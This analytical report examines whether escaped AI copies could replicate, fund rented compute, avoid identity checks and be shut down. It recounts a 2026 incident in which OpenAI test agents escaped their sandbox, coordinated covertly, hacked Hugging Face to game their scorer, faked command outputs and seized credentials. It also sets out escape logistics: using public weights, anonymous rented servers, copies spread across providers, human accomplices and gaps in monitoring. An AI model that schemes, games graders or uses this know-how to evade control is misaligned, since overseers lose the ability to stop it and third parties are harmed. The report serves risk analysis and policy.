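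An open-weight model doesn't have this problem, because any agent can download the weights. Without any suggestion from the researchers, some of the agents in Palisade's study worked out that Qwen's weights were available on Hugging Face and had the target machine download them from there. Opus 4.6 did this most often. The agent's original machine then has to send almost no data, so a limit on outgoing data would not slow the copying.

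Nobody can recall open weights either. An owner who found an open-weight agent misbehaving could stop it and wipe the machine, but anyone could still get the same model and start again.

Training a model to refuse offers little protection once its weights are public. AISI notes that people can remove an open-weight model's refusals cheaply, and that developers cannot fix weaknesses in copies they don't host. Qwen3.5-122B's 77 refusals in 124 runs would therefore inconvenience a casual user but not stop a determined one.

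The gap between open-weight and closed models determines how long an ability stays behind a developer's defences. AISI estimated the gap at four to eight months in late 2025. The lower figure came from a broad set of tests and the higher one from long tasks, which are closer to what an escaping agent would have to do. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, are still some months behind the best closed models.

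The gap between open-weight and closed models varies by skill. In mid-2026, the trade publication SecureWorld reported in a headline that GLM-5.2 had matched Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding software bugs, but a headline about one skill is weak evidence about the overall gap. Palisade's results are more directly relevant. The best closed model of November 2025 in that study, Opus 4.5, succeeded 16 per cent of the time without refusals. By May 2026, the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B had overtaken it with 33 per cent, though Opus 4.6 was still far ahead of both.

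If open-weight models lag by four to eight months, they would have reached the level of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, between June and October. GLM-5.2's results in October fit that estimate but can't confirm it, because Zhou and Freeman used such different targets.

The most capable open-weight models are among the largest and need servers with several powerful chips, which limits where they could copy themselves. Smaller models can run on many more machines but fail more often. That trade-off is becoming less severe. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a working copy in 25 runs, while its successor of the same size did so in four of 31. Qwen3.6-27B, running on a single chip, did better than a model more than four times its size that needed two chips.

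## What it would cost an escaped copy to keep running

A model that has copied itself to a rented server must pay for it every month, or the owner rents the server to somebody else and the copy stops running. Whether an escaped copy could support itself therefore depends on what chips cost, how many it needs and how much it could earn.

### The rent

The rental price of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that many providers still offer, is a useful starting point. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual deals at neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October. The median advertised price was higher, at $3.53, in a sample of 36 listings from 34 providers. An escaped copy would probably pay closer to the advertised price, since discounts tend to go to large customers who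 sign long contracts.

Servers for large models usually hold eight chips, so a month's rental is 8 × 24 × 30 = 5,760 chip-hours. That costs $15,782 at the price in actual deals and $20,333 at the advertised price. Newer chips are much more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour and its B300 at $10.85 in late November. At those prices, an eight-chip server costs about $55,000 a month with B200s or $62,000 with B300s.

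The number of chips a copy needs depends mainly on memory, because the model's weights have to fit. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory. The table covers two Qwen models from Palisade's experiments, a model with a trillion parameters, and a ten-terabyte model of the kind Hjalmar Wijk considered in 2024. The trillion-parameter model is the same size as Kimi K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025. The last row is a guess at what a closed frontier model might need.

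| Model | H100s needed | Monthly rent at $2.74 an hour | Monthly rent at $3.53 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $1,973 | $2,542 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 2 | $3,946 | $5,083 |
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 16 | $31,565 | $40,666 |
| Ten terabytes | 160 | $315,648 | $406,656 |

Many instances can share these chips, though each needs some extra memory for the text it is working on. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and a trillion-parameter model fills 1,000 of those. If a long session needs about 7 gigabytes, the remaining 280 are enough for 40 instances. Each instance's share of the rent is then $789 a month at the lower price.

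A similar rough calculation for the ten-terabyte model gives a cost of about $1,050 a month per instance. Wijk thought twenty linked servers might produce 15,000 fragments of text a second, which is enough for 300 instances if each writes 50 a second.

### Compared with a person

The US federal government's 2025 poverty guideline for a person living alone was $15,650 a year, or $1,304 a month. An instance of the trillion-parameter model costs about 60 per cent as much to run. If it worked all 720 hours of the month, it could cover its share of the hardware rent by earning $1.10 an hour. Its running cost is still well above the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, which is $3 a day, or about $90 a month.

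But an escaped copy can't rent two-fifths of a chip. The first instance costs $31,565 a month, as much as the combined income of 24 people at the American poverty guideline, and the other 39 cost almost nothing extra. The low cost per instance applies only if the AI has useful work for all 40. If it has enough for only ten, each has to bring in $3,157 a month. If all 40 run but have paid work only a tenth of the time, each has to earn about $11 per hour of paid work.

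The price of chips matters just as much. Charbel-Raphael Segerie's break-even example from 2024 assumed that each chip cost a dollar an hour and earned $1.10. An AI with the same earnings would now lose $1.64 an hour on each chip. H100 prices were still rising in late November, although the chip is four years old. Newer chips don't necessarily help. Eight B200s, with about 180 gigabytes each, would hold the trillion-parameter model and 62 instances, at $884 per instance.

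A small model costs far less to run. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices*, a website that tracks more than 35 providers, listed the RTX 4090, a chip made for gaming computers, for as little as six cents an hour, or $43 a month. The chip has 24 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen3.6-27B would need about 13.5 if each parameter took half a byte, though that compression would probably make the model somewhat less capable. The site also listed an H100 for 16 cents an hour. These are the lowest of many offers, and an AI that needed sixteen matching chips for a month would be unlikely to find them at that price.

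An agent running on an open-weight model might not need to rent chips at all. Many companies host popular open-weight models and charge by the amount of text processed. The agent could keep its harness on an ordinary cheap server and buy only the inference it used, so it would not have to pay for 40 instances to get one. However, the hosting company could read all of the agent's text. This option also would not work for a model whose weights are secret or have been altered, because no company would be offering that model.

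Unlike a person, a copy that couldn't afford to keep running could shut down and resume later. It could leave its weights in storage, along with a small program to restart it. Storing a terabyte costs perhaps $20 to $30 a month. The copy could do nothing while it was stored, and whoever owned the storage could delete it.

### Where the money would come from

In its 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR considered whether rogue AIs could fund themselves through email fraud, in which criminals pose as a colleague or supplier to get a business to send them a payment. METR estimated that they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year if they took over 5 per cent of that market. It said they couldn't legally buy chips in bulk without human help, but thought they could probably get round identity checks or buy retail chips, which it estimated made up about 10 per cent of the world's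 inference capacity.

The revenue estimate shows how much money is there to be stolen, but not that AIs could get it. In 2024, victims told the FBI they had lost $2.77 billion to this kind of fraud. Five per cent of that is $139 million, so a figure in the hundreds of millions has to include losses that were unreported or outside the United States. Human criminals can use AI too, and would compete for the same victims. The 10 per cent figure for retail chips has probably fallen, because AI companies have since bought huge numbers of data-centre chips.

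At October's price, $100 million would rent about 4,170 H100s for a year. That is enough for 260 sets of sixteen, which could run roughly 10,400 instances of the trillion-parameter model. An operation of this size would be very large for a criminal gang but very small for an AI company, given that Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX alone costs 150 times as much per year.

The record of agents that have actually handled money is much less impressive than these sums. The best-known rich AI is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X, which the New Zealand artist Andy Ayrey created in 2024. The investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Later that year somebody else created a cryptocurrency token inspired by its posts, the chatbot promoted the token, and people sent some to its wallet. As the price rose, its holdings became worth more than a million dollars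 on paper. This money came from a gift and from speculators who enjoyed the story, and a thousand copies could not all have got rich that way. Ayrey also looked after both the chatbot and the wallet.

Anthropic tested a more ordinary kind of business in *Project Vend* (2025). For about a month, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small shop in the company's office, choosing the stock, setting prices and dealing with customers. People from the firm Andon Labs did the physical work. The agent lost money, selling some items below cost and letting customers talk it into discounts. It also paid no rent for its chips, so its real loss was bigger than its accounts showed. Newer models did better in a second phase later that year. The shop is a poor guide to what an AI could earn from strangers, because the customers were mostly Anthropic employees who knew they were dealing with an AI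 and enjoyed testing it.

*AI agents find $4.6M in blockchain smart contract exploits*, a study Anthropic published in December 2025, comes closer to comparing income with running costs. Smart contracts are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, so a thief can profit from a flaw in one. Researchers had agents examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, in a simulation with no real money at risk. The agents found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in all. The GPT-5 agent's search cost $3,476 at the prices OpenAI charged its customers, so a thief would have made $218, or about 6 per cent, before other expenses.

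That is almost exactly break-even, and models have improved a great deal in the year since, so today's models may more than cover their costs. But defenders can run the same search for flaws, an attacker can profit from each flaw only once, and stolen money is harder to spend than wages.

Some people have tried to build agents that support themselves. *Automaton*, open-source software that Sigil Wen released in February 2026, gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet and shuts the agent down when it can no longer pay for its server. A person normally makes the first deposit, and the agent pays to use models that other companies run. The design shows that software can handle the payments. An agent's balance is weak evidence that it earns income, because the money could come from customers or from the person who started the agent and wants it to look successful.

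None of these agents is known to have earned money from strangers and used it to pay for the chips its own weights ran on. The ROME agent mined cryptocurrency at Alibaba, but its owner was paying for the chips. The lack of evidence may be partly because developers have little interest in trying this, since they would rather keep a profitable agent's earnings than let it spend them on servers. A criminal whose agent did pay for its own chips would also keep that secret.

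### A tenant without a name

An escaped copy with enough money might still be unable to rent compute. An AI is not a legal person, so it can't sign a contract, open a bank account or hold a credit card in its own right. It would have to use somebody else's name or find a provider that didn't ask for one.

How much identity and payment checks matter depends on the size of the order, and for a few servers they may matter very little. One participant in the 2024 LessWrong debate had rented three without an identity check, and some smaller providers accept cryptocurrency. These providers' terms of service typically require accurate account details and forbid illegal use. A tenant that broke them could lose its server without notice and would have no practical way to complain.

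Large orders are harder to place. Providers tend to sell big clusters of new chips on contracts that last months or years, with deposits and credit checks. They want to know who the customer is, mainly to make sure they get paid. When chips are scarce, providers can choose their customers, and a new company with no track record is unlikely to get priority. An escaped copy would therefore find it much easier to survive on sixteen old chips than to get several thousand new ones.

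### What the law requires

No general law in the United States requires a compute provider to identify its customers. The government came closest in January 2024, when the Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to set up customer identification programmes like those in other industries. The proposal also covered the training of large AI models that could be used in cyberattacks.

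The department took comments until 29 April 2024 and has not issued a final rule. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no step after that date, and the entry in the AGORA database of AI policy, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, still describes the rule as not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

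The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had objected, asking for separate rules for the two orders and arguing that programmes to deter abuse, based on good security practice, would work better than checking identities. The Chamber represents companies that would have had to pay for the checks, but its argument is fairly good in the case of escaped AIs. An AI using a real person's name could pass an identity check, but a provider looking for suspicious behaviour might still notice it. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so it would also have missed any AI that rented through an American company.

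Since then, American policy on renting chips has focused almost entirely on China. Until recently, the export rules did not cover even rentals to Chinese companies. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

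A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must carry out "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks on who owns or controls them. The aim is to find companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides such companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. Data centres that already provided that much have 90 days to get a licence, and the public can comment until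 19 January 2027.

An H100 scores about 15,800 on that measure, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. A tenant with sixteen is at 2 per cent of that, and even the ten-terabyte model, with 160, is at about a fifth. More importantly, the rule is based on a customer's country, and an escaped AI doesn't have one. A data centre checking for Chinese owners might catch an escaped AI by accident if it came across a company that seemed to have no owner, but it has little reason to check that carefully on a customer renting two servers.

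The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. According to Morrison Foerster, this also removed an export category for model weights. Controls on weights would not have stopped a model from copying itself illegally, though they might have given companies another reason to guard the weights.

Two other measures come closer to checking on individual tenants. Under a rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026), companies in China can receive certain American chips only if the buyer uses "rigorous Know Your Customer" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely. An American chip in a Chinese data centre may come with a stricter duty to identify remote users than the same chip in an American one. *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) reports that in June Representatives Josh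 Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a bill under which cloud providers could choose to tell the Department of Commerce when they suspected that a foreign adversary was misusing their services. This would be useful if it made providers more willing to share their suspicions, but providers that don't monitor their tenants would have nothing to report.

Rules elsewhere vary. China has required people to give their real identity for services such as internet access and domain names since 2017, and its big cloud companies verify their customers. The European Union's AI Act places duties on developers, sellers and users of AI systems, but doesn't require compute providers to identify their customers. Wijk pointed out in 2024 that an escaped copy could look for the least demanding country. The November rule may slightly reduce its options by requiring licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia,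 Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the chips are for companies that have their headquarters in the United States or an American parent company.

### Using someone else's name or chips

A human accomplice would solve most of the identity problem, because a person has a name and a bank account and can do physical tasks. The accomplice wouldn't have to know that they were working for an AI. For example, someone who answered an advertisement to manage a small company remotely might never ask who owned it.

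But the accomplice would also gain power over the AI. The person whose name is on the account can close it, stop passing on the money or go to the police, and an AI can't sue. The AI could hire several people so that no one of them was essential, but it would have to pay more wages, and more people might talk. A willing accomplice who understood the situation would be more reliable, but might also want a say in what the AI did, which would make it hard to tell whether the person was helping an escaped AI or was a criminal using one.

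An AI running on stolen computers would pay no rent and would not have to give a name. But the owners would normally cut it off once they discovered it, whereas a provider has a reason to leave a paying customer alone. The AI would therefore have to keep replacing its machines. That may be practical for a small model, which can run on many kinds of computer. A large model would need a cluster, whose owner would probably notice the theft, so it might do better to steal money and use it to rent computers.

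### A different owner

Even if an escaped copy had an income, a name to rent under and sixteen H100s, it would still be running on hardware that another company owns and can switch off.

A compute provider renting to an escaped copy would be worse at controlling it than the developer was. The provider sees less of what the copy does, doesn't know what normal behaviour for the model looks like, and earns money for as long as the copy keeps renting. The copy still depends on compute it doesn't control, but this protects people only if the provider finds out that its customer is an escaped AI.

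The copy's access to compute would also be less secure in some ways than it was at home, where the developer bought chips years ahead to make sure the model could run. A rented server can be lost for reasons unrelated to suspicion, such as a failed payment, a bankruptcy or a customer who offers more. Cheap servers are especially prone to this. On 3 December 2026, *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)*, a price-comparison page that earns commission from some sellers, classed 53 of its 82 listings as spot or community offers. Spot servers are spare capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, and community servers belong to individuals or small firms that rent out their own machines through a larger company's website. The cheapest listing was a community server, at 50 cents an hour for a chip with 192 gigabytes of memory. An AI that relied on such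 offers would save a great deal of money but would have to move often.

The AI could rent compute from many providers at once. If it had a complete copy with each of ten providers, it would not matter much if one of them found out. Suppose each provider has a 20 per cent chance of shutting down its copy in any given month. If those chances are independent, all ten copies would be shut down in the same month only about once in ten million months (0.2^10). In other months, the surviving copies could replace those that were lost.

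Spreading across providers works well if each one runs a complete copy, but badly if a single copy is split between them, because a split model stops when any of its servers does. If the ten-terabyte model rented each of its twenty servers from a different company, it would have about a 1 per cent chance (0.8^20) of getting through a month without an interruption, so it would do better to rent them all from one company. Spreading the risk therefore means paying for several complete copies. Ten copies of the trillion-parameter model would cost about $316,000 a month, while ten copies of Qwen3.6-27B on H100s would cost less than $20,000.

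Ten landlords are also less independent than they look. The comparison page sorted its 82 listings under only five providers. A website that rents out machines for hundreds of small owners can close a tenant's account with all of them at once. Separate providers may lease space in the same data centre, use the same payment processor, or act on the same warning from a developer or a government. If there were a 2 per cent chance each month of an event that removed every copy at once, the chance over a year would be 22 per cent (1 − 0.98^12), and the one-in-ten-million figure would greatly understate the risk.

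Many small compute providers would probably have less power over an escaped AI than one large provider. None of them could shut down every copy, and each would know less about the copies as a whole than a single provider would. Most would also have fewer security staff than a big cloud company. But the AI would have less privacy, since each additional provider might notice something odd and mention it to someone.

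If the AI bought its own chips, it would no longer need to pay rent or rely on a provider. A year's rent for one H100 at October's price is about $24,000, so for an AI with a steady income, buying might pay for itself fairly quickly. The AI would then need a building, a lot of electricity, an internet connection and someone to replace failed parts. The building's owner, the power company and the person replacing parts could each switch the machines off, though only the person replacing parts would be likely to know what the machines were for.

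## Whether owners notice and switch off a misbehaving model in time

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI controlled the computers its agents ran on, could read nearly everything they wrote, and could have stopped them at any time. It saw the first signs of trouble in late May but did not begin the shutdown that ended the episode until 19 July. By then, the agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. This is the most detailed published case of how long an owner can take to shut down misbehaving agents.

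### A hacking test with impossible tasks

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must find and use weaknesses in software. OpenAI runs the test to learn how dangerous a new model could be, so it had turned off the filters that normally block hacking. According to its August 2026 technical report on the incident, OpenAI intended each agent to work in an isolated sandbox with no internet access. The agents could reach one shared internal service, which supplied software packages.

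The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and many of those were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

The trouble had started earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own, turning the service into a message board. They could do this without breaking into anything because OpenAI had given them all the same password for the service. By 26 May, some agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

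### Eight weeks of warnings

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | One team saw agents using the message board and getting onto the internet | Reports no shutdown |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to the message board and to agents probing the research network | Let the test run continue |
| 5 July | The package service had crashed, and staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords, rebuilt it, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
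| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual account activity | Began stopping the test runs five and a half hours later |

OpenAI doesn't explain why its staff let the run continue on 27 June. A hacking test produces alarming traffic even when it goes to plan, so the alert may have looked harmless. But the staff had already worked out that agents were using the package service to talk to one another and to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the test.

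The leaders responsible for responding to incidents also still didn't understand on 5 July that the message board existed or why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and the on-call staff had found it in June. They treated the crash as an ordinary security problem. Their staff closed the security hole, reported it to the software's maker, and restarted the tests. By 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

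OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, objected that OpenAI should have written "should" instead of "could". The critic is right at least about 27 June, because staff already knew the agents had got round restrictions, and stopping one test run would have caused little disruption.

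### The attack on Hugging Face

The fullest account of what the agents did next is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers from METR and Redwood Research who examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices. According to their report, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. On the evening of 8 July, one of them, stuck on an impossible task, started a new message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

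The agents divided up the work. While it was active, one agent with a large budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board. The agents it recruited often passed parts of their jobs to others. They made rules for claiming tasks and vetoing plans, but these sometimes failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky proposal, then took their silence as consent.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face passwords exposed in a public dataset. The next day, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. In under 13 hours, they went from one small part of the system to administrator access across several groups of machines. They also downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's source code.

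Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, about two days after those first commands. OpenAI began stopping them just over eight days after the commands, although, unlike Hugging Face, it had their written reasoning. Hugging Face noticed the damage first, but it could remove the agents only from its own systems.

On 19 July, some agents were still breaking into systems, and by then their targets were OpenAI's own. The alert came at 12:03. While staff investigated, agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some for the tool that had raised the alert, and then took full control of one of the underlying machines. OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to disable the tool with those credentials. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37.

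Over the next few hours, they removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 20 July, they found that passwords the agents had matched ones stolen from Hugging Face, and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. By 23 July, OpenAI had reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July, it stopped training and inference for the research model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version from the same family that had been handling a small amount of traffic.

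The off switch worked once staff used it, and OpenAI reports no agent in July that kept running after an attempt to stop it. But staff did not use it until 54 days after the first sighting of disallowed internet access, and the company then took another ten days to find the last version of the model on its own computers.

### Whether the models ever left

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and on a machine that somebody had rented from the cloud company Modal. This code was ordinary software that carried out the agents' commands, while the models themselves were running on OpenAI's hardware.

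OpenAI doesn't report that any weights left its systems or that any model ran elsewhere, but it doesn't expressly rule out either. The outside investigation provides some indirect evidence. Wijk and colleagues tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that agents whose OpenAI transcripts they held were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity between 7 and 13 July. A copy running on somebody else's chips would have left no such transcript, so any such copy can have contributed very little to the board.

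This doesn't rule out a copy that posted nothing, and it doesn't cover 19 July, when agents had much wider access to OpenAI's systems. Some forum users argued that copying out the weights would have set off more alarms than the break-in did. That is less reassuring now that OpenAI is known to have had several alarms and let the tests continue. A better reason to doubt that the weights were copied out is that the agents had no obvious use for them. They were looking for information about their test, which a second copy of the model would not have supplied.

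### Cheating a scorer

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and reject any improperly obtained answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it judged that 97 were interested in the scorer. OpenAI had not turned on a check for improperly obtained answers, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had.

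The agents don't seem to have cared much about survival. Several ran experiments that were likely to crash their own runs, because the results would help the others. One was allowed to run such an experiment only if it accepted "permadeath", and it decided to go ahead. Another was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but its last recorded reasoning was that it should keep its promise.

The agents sometimes tried to preserve information. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* describes how the agents that communicated through an old wiki website in June also saved notes there in case OpenAI terminated individual agents. When the site's administrator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, one agent created a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". Saving this information helped later agents continue the work, but it did not keep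 any model running.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, as long as it did not imply that the model had malicious goals of its own. Even without such goals, the agents were not easy to control. Many recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered telling a human about the misbehaviour, and none that did.

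### How good the evidence is

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They had agreed with the company to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. Their scope excluded how OpenAI investigated and planned to fix the problem, as well as the break-in to the company's own systems on 19 July. The timeline of alerts and shutdowns therefore rests almost entirely on OpenAI's account, though the company hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings.

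OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report. The investigators said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their roughly 1,300 transcripts covered a little over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the board, and most were too long for a person to read in the time available. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, for much of the reading and caught it making several errors.

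The counts of agents and motives are therefore approximate. The reported delays are more reliable, because they come from dated records and a company has little reason to exaggerate how slowly it responded. But the list of warnings is probably incomplete, since OpenAI might have missed some or chosen not to mention them.

### What each of the owner's powers achieved

OpenAI could have read the agents' reasoning throughout, and in it the agents wrote openly about cheating and deceiving the scorer. OpenAI already had systems for checking its models' reasoning, but had used them mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff, and much less on research runs like these. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI built this monitoring with the incident in mind, so catching the same incident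 is a fairly easy test.

The agents' attempts to falsify the record had also begun to work. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained faked results for commands the agents appeared to have run. All the known examples were small trials. The agents didn't disguise their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. A monitor that compared their reasoning with their actions could have caught them, but one that checked only the commands might have missed some of this.

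Budget limits might have helped, but OpenAI had deliberately set them high to find out the most its models could do. Some agents could run for several days, and those that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. The agents were exposed in early July because they used the package service so heavily that it crashed.

An accident on 12 July showed that ending instances can weaken an attack. At about 01:30, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has explained why, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. Activity on the board fell sharply, and the attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Hundreds of agents had organised themselves across two companies' systems, but most could do nothing more once their runs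 ended.

Ending a run does not remove what it leaves behind, though. On 19 July, according to Axios, a different internal model found security keys left over from earlier agents' activity and used them to create a new administrator credential for itself. Training had also preserved some of the agents' habits. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents were using the first message board and getting onto the internet, and some of that training had rewarded agents for getting round restrictions. OpenAI wiped the board when it rebuilt the package service on 6 July, but new agents running on the same weights started another two days later.

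OpenAI withdrew passwords and network access in early July, but this worked only briefly because the agents soon found another way out. They then used passwords belonging to Hugging Face's customers, which OpenAI could not cancel, until Hugging Face cut the agents off. One agent that lost its access thought the error meant the server was overloaded and decided to wait for the server to recover.

OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the copies from where researchers had kept them, and began changing the encryption keys. It did not say that it had deleted the weights. Storing them keeps the model available for study, although the outside investigators were not allowed to run it. The extra checkpoint that turned up on 29 July shows how easily an owner can miss a copy.

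The case gives some support to Kapoor and Narayanan's view that known methods would have prevented the break-in. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI gave models the instructions and agent harness it uses for its customers' coding agents. With these, the models' tendency to break into forbidden systems during the test could fall to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI had those protections in July, but had not applied them to the models it was testing for dangerous abilities.

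### The September escape

On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training for two weeks in late July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the pause covered reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. The company also restricted access to model weights and began monitoring the reasoning of agents in training and testing. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had argued that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to pause.

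Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that, under the new rules, the monitoring should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must pause the run. This reverses the approach taken on 27 June, when a run continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it.

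A month later, on 20 September, a research model that was supposed to be offline sent questions to a public chatbot while working on an information-search task. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access OpenAI had reported since announcing its new security measures.

OpenAI noticed the problem much sooner in September than in July. Monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). In July, the final alert had come eleven and a half days after agents regained internet access. OpenAI's delay in July had been mostly in noticing and deciding, but in September the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before somebody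 stopped it by hand.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It also stopped running them with tools and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it expects to "hit pause" again. These pauses show that an owner will sometimes delay its most important work, which counts against the fear that companies will never switch off a model they rely on. However, each pause lasted two weeks or less and came only after an incident.

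One quick alert is also weak evidence of how many cases OpenAI misses. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got round restrictions on an Australian government website in June, and that the company did not tell the authorities until September. The research group Transluce said it had found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. Kahn wrote that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this.

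### Thirty-five seconds after an order

*Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This stops an agent fairly completely, and it should prevent a repeat of September's two-and-a-half-hour delay if someone gives the order and the system works. OpenAI also said that its frontier training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the containment.

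The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the order. Before that, the agent has to do something a monitor can recognise, the monitor has to raise an alert, and a person or an automatic rule has to decide to act. In July, staff began to stop the agents 11 days, 17 hours and 31 minutes after the agents had returned to the internet. The new system would not have shortened that period, because nobody had yet given an order.

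Even if everyone meets the new deadlines, stopping a model can take just over an hour. The alert and the decision can take 30 minutes each, and the halt itself takes 35 seconds, about 1 per cent of the total. That hour starts only when the monitoring detects something, and it missed most of what happened in July. Outside researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents that summer found several ways for an agent to avoid it.

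Staff also have to know which job to stop. That is easy when a single training run has set off an alarm. It was harder on 19 July, when the agents' activity was spread across many runs, and harder still for the checkpoint that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July. Staff could have stopped that checkpoint in seconds on any of the six days before then if they had known it was running.

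## Whether escaped copies could be found and shut down

OpenAI's 35-second halt works only on computers that OpenAI controls. If copies of a model were running on other people's machines, its developer would have to find those machines and get their owners to shut the copies down. There is no known case of a developer having to do this, so the best evidence comes from how much hardware a copy needs and from past campaigns against malicious software.

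Shutting down one escaped copy of an AI would not stop the others, and the pursuers might not know how many there were. The developer would normally still have the same weights, however, so it could help the search by running the model in a sealed environment and watching how it tried to find servers, money and accomplices. This would help less if the escaped copies had retrained themselves or switched to another model.

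### What would give a copy away

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts. A trillion-parameter model needs two such servers, so it would use about 20 kilowatts, as much as 17 average American homes. That would be conspicuous in a flat but not in an office building, and nobody would notice it in a data centre that uses tens of megawatts. A budget of $100 million would rent 4,170 H100s for a year, and they would need more than 5 megawatts. A power company would know about a new customer of that size, but an AI could spread the chips over many buildings.

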